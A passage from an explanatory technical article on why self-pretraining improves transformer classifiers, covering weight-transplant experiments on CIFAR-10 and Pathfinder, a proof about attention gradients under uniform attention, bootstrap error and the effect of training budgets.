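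The dataset swap separates the two benefits more clearly. After pretraining on Pathfinder drawings, the three-layer CIFAR-10 model reached 97% training accuracy, against 96% for the self-pretrained model, but only 57% validation accuracy, against 72%. Drawings of lines contain little information about animals or vehicles, so the improved fit probably comes from something general about the starting weights. The 15-point difference in validation accuracy can't come from a closer fit, because the two models fit their training images almost equally well. Pretraining on CIFAR-10 images must also have helped the network generalise.

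Other kinds of unrelated pretraining can help. Amos and colleagues trained Pythia, a language model with 70 million weights, on the pixel sequences. It reached 52.6% accuracy when started from random weights and 67.4% when started from weights pretrained on text. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), a small model first learned through self-play, without any natural data. When it then trained on text, CIFAR-10 images or audio, it needed less data to reach a low validation loss than a model started from random weights. That experiment trained models to predict data rather than classify it, so it is evidence that pretraining speeds up learning, but not that it improves classification accuracy.

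### Which weights carry the benefit

Coser and colleagues traced much of the problem to attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions. For each position, the network computes a query, a key and a value vector. The dot product of one position's query with another's key gives a score, and a softmax turns each query's scores into weights that add up to 1. The output at each position is the weighted average of all the value vectors. MLP layers then process each position separately.

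To find out how much attention learns from labels, the researchers froze all the attention weights at their random initial values and trained the rest of the network from scratch. Accuracy stayed the same on ListOps and two text tasks and rose from 50.3% to 53.5% on CIFAR-10, so training the attention weights had brought no benefit on these four tasks. On the fifth task, Pathfinder, freezing them reduced accuracy from 67.2% to 50%, the same as guessing.

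The small improvement on CIFAR-10 might be a regularisation effect, since a network with fewer adjustable weights has less capacity to memorise images. Even so, a network that does just as well with random attention is making poor use of a component that should help it.

The researchers then copied some of the self-pretrained weights into a network whose other weights were random, and trained the whole network on the labels. The table gives mean validation accuracy over five seeds for the deeper models. The input embedding layer turns each pixel into a vector, and the normalisation weights rescale the vectors inside the network.

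| Weights transplanted | CIFAR-10 (%) | Pathfinder (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 67.2 |
| Attention | 53.2 | 68.6 |
| Attention and input embedding | 57.8 | 70.9 |
| Attention, input embedding and normalisation | 71.4 | 78.1 |
| MLP, input embedding and normalisation | 49.5 | 66.9 |
| All | 72.1 | 85.0 |

On CIFAR-10, transferring only the pretrained attention, input embedding and normalisation weights gave almost all the benefit of pretraining. Transferring the MLP weights instead of the attention weights removed that benefit. Attention weights alone did little in these models, probably because they work properly only on inputs like those from pretraining. Random weights elsewhere in the model change those inputs, and the mismatch can grow from layer to layer.

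One-layer models avoid much of this problem. On CIFAR-10, transplanting only the query and key weights raised accuracy from 48.6% to 60.7%. Transplanting all the weights gave 60.3%, and transplanting all but the query and key weights gave only 50.2%. Results were similar on Pathfinder, where the query and key weights alone gave 70.4% and the full set gave 70.5%.

Transplanting more of the pretrained weights didn't always help. Adding the normalisation weights to the query and key weights reduced the one-layer CIFAR-10 result to 52.1%, while adding the input embedding as well raised it to 64%. Because the tests measure validation accuracy, they show which weights help but not whether those weights improve the fit to the training data or the generalisation.

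In the first layer of the CIFAR-10 model, the query weights moved a straight-line distance of 7.9 during training from scratch, compared with 24.5 during self-pretraining and another 49.6 during fine-tuning. Pretraining didn't hold these weights close to their starting point, although we might expect it to under the version of the regularisation account in which later training changes little. But distance alone can't show whether the weights left their basin of attraction.

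### Why labels may teach attention so little

With random query and key weights, each position gives nearly equal attention to every other position. Coser and colleagues found that one-layer models concentrated their attention on nearby positions after self-pretraining. These models receive position information as a pattern of sine waves added to each input. In a small synthetic task, the models still concentrated their attention on nearby positions when the researchers removed everything from the input except the sine waves.

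The individual query and key weights in that task still had almost the same distribution as random weights. The structure was in their product, which determines the attention scores. This agrees with the digit network result, where drawing initial weights from histograms of the pretrained weights gave little of the benefit of pretraining.

Building in a preference for nearby positions helped less than self-pretraining, which suggests that the network needs more than this preference. In single CIFAR-10 runs from scratch, accuracy rose from 50.1% to 56.4% with ALiBi, which lowers each attention score in proportion to distance, and to 59.4% with FIRE, which learns how distance should affect the score. Self-pretraining with the usual sine waves reached 72.2%. On Pathfinder, the network has to trace a line across a drawing, so it must connect distant pixels as well as nearby ones. Combining ALiBi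 with the sine waves on this task gave 67.8% from scratch, hardly better than the sine waves alone, but 90.1% after self-pretraining.

Coser and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model, labels can provide no initial signal for learning a useful attention pattern. Consider a sequence of $L$ vectors $X_1,\dots,X_L$, each with mean zero. The score between positions $i$ and $j$ is $\alpha\Delta_{ij}$, where $\Delta$ is the pattern to learn and $\alpha$ is its strength. Training can adjust only $\alpha$, which starts at zero. The argument has four steps:

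1. The attention weights are

$$a_{ij}(\alpha)=\frac{\exp(\alpha\Delta_{ij})}{\sum_k\exp(\alpha\Delta_{ik})}.$$

At $\alpha=0$ they all equal $1/L$, so attention is uniform.

2. The output at position $i$ is $o_i=\sum_j a_{ij}X_j$. The classifier receives only the average of the outputs,

$$h=\frac{1}{L}\sum_i o_i=\sum_j\Big(\frac{1}{L}\sum_i a_{ij}\Big)X_j.$$

This average depends on how much attention each vector receives in total, but not on which positions give it.

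3. Adding a constant to a whole row of scores doesn't change the softmax, so we can assume that each row of $\Delta$ adds up to zero. As $\alpha$ increases from zero, each attention weight then changes at the rate $\Delta_{ij}/L$, and the average changes at the rate

$$h'(0)=\frac{1}{L^2}\sum_j\Big(\sum_i\Delta_{ij}\Big)X_j.$$

If each column of $\Delta$ also sums to zero, every vector gains as much attention from some positions as it loses from others. The average then doesn't change, so the gradient of the label loss with respect to $\alpha$ is zero.

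4. The reconstruction loss compares each output with the vector at its own position before any averaging. Its gradient at $\alpha=0$ is

$$-\frac{1}{L^2}\sum_{i,j}\Delta_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}[X_i\cdot X_j].$$

If the pattern increases attention between similar vectors and reduces it between dissimilar ones, this gradient is negative. Gradient descent therefore strengthens the pattern.

Suppose, as an invented example, that four positions have the values 1, 1, −1 and −1, and each has to predict its own value from the other three. With uniform attention, the first position predicts $(1-1-1)/3=-1/3$, for a squared error of about 1.78. If each position instead gives a weight of 0.6 to the other position with the same value and 0.2 to each of the remaining two, the first position predicts 0.2 and its squared error falls to 0.64. By symmetry, the other positions improve by the same amount. The average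 of all four predictions is zero in both cases, so a classifier that uses only this average gets no benefit from the better attention pattern.

The proof covers only the gradient at exactly uniform attention. Random weights make attention only nearly uniform, so the label gradient may be small rather than zero, which would slow training without preventing it. Full transformers also apply nonlinear layers before averaging, which can make the average depend on where attention comes from. The researchers describe their result as "one possible obstruction, not the full explanation".

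### What carries over to ordinary image classifiers

A convolutional network has much less need to learn which pixels are close together, because each of its filters combines a small patch of neighbouring pixels even when its weights are random. The main problem that Coser and colleagues identify therefore can't arise in the same form in the ResNet-50 that Selfie used.

Ordinary vision transformers also use attention, but start with more spatial structure. A common design cuts a 224-pixel photograph into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so each input already contains a small piece of the image. The network has to learn how patches relate, but not how to assemble every edge from single pixels. Many vision transformers also make their prediction from a special extra token instead of an average over positions, so they don't meet the conditions of the proof.

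The two models also differed in how well they trained from scratch. The three-layer model of pixel sequences, which had only 64 features per position, reached 50% accuracy on greyscale CIFAR-10, while Selfie's network reached 95.5% on the colour version. When training from random weights already works this well, there is little failure of optimisation for pretraining to fix. These experiments show that self-pretraining can make labelled data easier to fit, but they don't explain cases where it makes the fit worse.

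### Learning from fresh data and from reused data

Optimisation can also matter when both networks end with the same training error. Nakkiran and colleagues compare two ways of training the same network for the same number of steps. In what they call the real world, the network passes repeatedly over a fixed training set. In the ideal world, every step uses new examples, so the network has no fixed set to memorise. If $f_t$ and $f_t^{\text{iid}}$ are the two networks after $t$ steps, then

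$$\text{TestError}(f_t)=\text{TestError}(f_t^{\text{iid}})+\big[\text{TestError}(f_t)-\text{TestError}(f_t^{\text{iid}})\big].$$

The first term measures how quickly the network learns from fresh data. The term in brackets, called the bootstrap error, measures how much worse the network does when it reuses examples instead. Like the equation for the generalisation gap, this equation is true by definition, so it is useful only if the bootstrap error turns out to be small.

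Testing that required millions of labelled images, so a generative model produced 6 million pictures resembling CIFAR-10 and an accurate classifier labelled them. Each network made 100 passes over 50,000 of these images in the real world and one pass over 5 million in the ideal world. The measure was soft error, which is one minus the average probability given to the correct class. Both runs stopped once the real-world network misclassified fewer than 1% of its training images.

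For a wide range of networks, test soft error was close whether training reused a fixed set of images or used fresh images at every step. Among 500 randomly chosen convolutional designs, the difference was often within 3 points. A convolutional network and a fully connected one could both fit 50,000 training images almost perfectly, but the convolutional network did better on test images. It also learned faster when trained on fresh images, by about enough to account for its better test results.

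They compared two checkpoints of a small Image-GPT, a transformer pretrained to generate ImageNet pictures: an early one after 131,000 steps and the final one after 1 million. The final checkpoint did better in both worlds. They found the same agreement between the two worlds when they compared random weights with ImageNet pretraining for a vision transformer and a fully connected network, although that pretraining used labels.

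Faster learning could look like regularisation, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that after 10,000 training steps on fresh images, a network started from random weights has a test error of 30% and a pretrained one has 20%. On a fixed training set, both reach 1% training error after the same number of steps. If reusing images barely raises test error up to that point, their test errors are again about 30% and 20%. The generalisation gaps are then about 29 and 19 points, so pretraining seems to have reduced overfitting. But the pretrained network had the same 10-point advantage when trained on fresh images, with no fixed training set to overfit.

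But learning quickly from fresh data is not purely an optimisation effect either. In the earlier linear model with one reused training example, the run from $(1.5,0)$ ended with one sixteenth of the squared error of the run from $(0,0)$. With fresh data, the expected gradient step shrinks both runs' weight errors by the same proportion, so the better start would have the same advantage at every step. The same prior knowledge therefore appears as better generalisation when the example is reused and as faster learning when the data is fresh.

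Erhan and colleagues' pretrained networks kept their advantage on a stream of 10 million digits, which is consistent with pretraining helping optimisation. Small labelled sets are a harder test of this explanation, because Nakkiran and colleagues report a larger bootstrap error with few examples and no data augmentation. Their Image-GPT experiment used only 2,000 labelled images and no augmentation. It shows that pretraining improved learning from both fresh and reused examples, but not that one improvement fully accounts for the other.

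Faster learning alone also can't explain Selfie's higher training loss, because a network that improves faster on new images will usually improve faster on its training images too. But in the framework, test error also depends on how long a network keeps improving before it has fitted the training set. In one experiment, augmentation barely changed how fast a ResNet-18 learned from fresh images, but it made the network take longer to fit the fixed training set. If pretraining similarly delays memorisation of individual images, training loss could stay higher while test accuracy keeps rising. The wrong-label experiments found some evidence of such a delay.

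### How training budgets change the measured gain

If training from scratch is slow rather than stuck, the measured benefit of pretraining depends on when training stops. Self-pretraining also adds computation. Coser and colleagues ran 200 passes of pretraining before 100 passes on the labels, so each pretrained network took about three times as long to train as the one trained from scratch.

Extra computation can't explain Amos and colleagues' CIFAR-10 result. A single pass of pretraining raised accuracy to 56%, and ten passes raised it to 71%, almost as high as 200 passes did. Pathfinder needed much more pretraining, with accuracy reaching 73% after 100 passes and 85% after 200. Amos and colleagues trained the networks without pretraining until validation accuracy had stopped improving for several passes, and they still found significant gains from pretraining when the pretrained and from-scratch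 networks used the same total computation.

Some of pretraining's advantage can be a head start. In the synthetic task, self-pretraining raised both training and test accuracy by about 10 points when labelled training lasted 20 passes over the data. Extending labelled training to 80 passes narrowed the difference, although the pretrained network still did better at most learning rates.

A short training budget can create most of the measured gain from pretraining. This happened with the frozen graph networks in *What Does Graph Self-Supervision Add to Node Classification?*, where the final classifier trained for only 100 steps. The untrained network's outputs were about 25 times smaller than those of the pretrained networks, so the classifier needed proportionally larger weights to make equally confident predictions, and 100 steps were too few to reach them.

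To confirm this, the researchers multiplied each network's outputs by a single number so that their average size matched. This doesn't change which classes a linear classifier can separate. In a test with three seeds, the untrained network's accuracy rose from 82.3% to 90.6%, while the pretrained average stayed at about 91.8%. The apparent gain from pretraining fell from 9.6 points to 1.2. Training the classifier for 5,000 steps on the original outputs similarly reduced the gain to 1.0 point. Most of the original gain therefore came from the scale of the outputs, much as the conditioning account would predict, and had little to do with what the network had learned about the data.

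Short training can also understate the benefit of pretraining. On CiteSeer, a network of scientific papers with few labels, pretraining gained 1.5 points with the 100-step classifier and 8.6 with the regularised one. After 100 steps, the classifier on the pretrained network had already fitted its training labels closely, with an average loss of 0.03, and had overfitted. It needed a stronger weight penalty, so more steps would not have corrected the comparison.
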